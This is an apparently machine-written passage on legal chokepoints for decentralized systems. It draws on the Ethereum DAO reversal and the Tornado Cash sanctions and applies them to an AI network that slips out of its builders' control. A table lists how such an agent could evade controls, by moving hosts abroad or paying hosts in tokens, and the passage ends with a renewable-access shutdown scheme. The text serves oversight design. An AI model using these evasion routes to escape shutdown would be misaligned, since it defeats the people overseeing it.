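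Operators can override a contract written in supposedly unchangeable code if enough of them act together. In 2016 a thief took about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund on Ethereum. After weeks of public argument, most of the network adopted new software that returned the money, even though the fund's own code had allowed the theft. This has rarely happened since.

Ethereum also relies on businesses to assemble transactions into blocks. Brownworth and colleagues found that businesses that did not comply with the sanctions on Tornado Cash assembled a growing share of blocks, but that fewer and fewer of these businesses processed its transactions. Further pressure on that small group could have made Tornado Cash's pools much harder to use.

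The law can act at several other points.

| Point | What the law can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Control who buys new chips and what security features they have | Millions of consumer chips are already in private hands |
| Hosting | Order a host to cut off an agent | The agent can move abroad, as Bitcoin miners did after China banned mining in 2021 |
| Exchanges | Forbid the conversion of an agent's tokens into ordinary money | The agent can pay some hosts directly in tokens |
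| Developers | Punish people who launch or maintain a harmful system | Some developers are anonymous, and others can no longer change the code |

After the 2022 sanctions, GitHub removed Tornado Cash's code from its website, and the company Circle froze digital dollars held at Tornado Cash's addresses. These measures worked better on ordinary users who wanted to obey the law than on determined criminals. Similar measures against an AI network would be most useful for keeping it small, since a model that needs thousands of paid participants cannot easily operate in secret. They would be much less reliable for stopping a dangerous model that a few hundred willing people could run.

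For such a model, the best time to act is before its builders give up control. They could make its access to computing expire every 30 days unless three of five independent parties renew it. If nobody acted, the system would stop, so the authorities would not have to find every machine running it. But any three of the five could also shut it down by refusing to renew.
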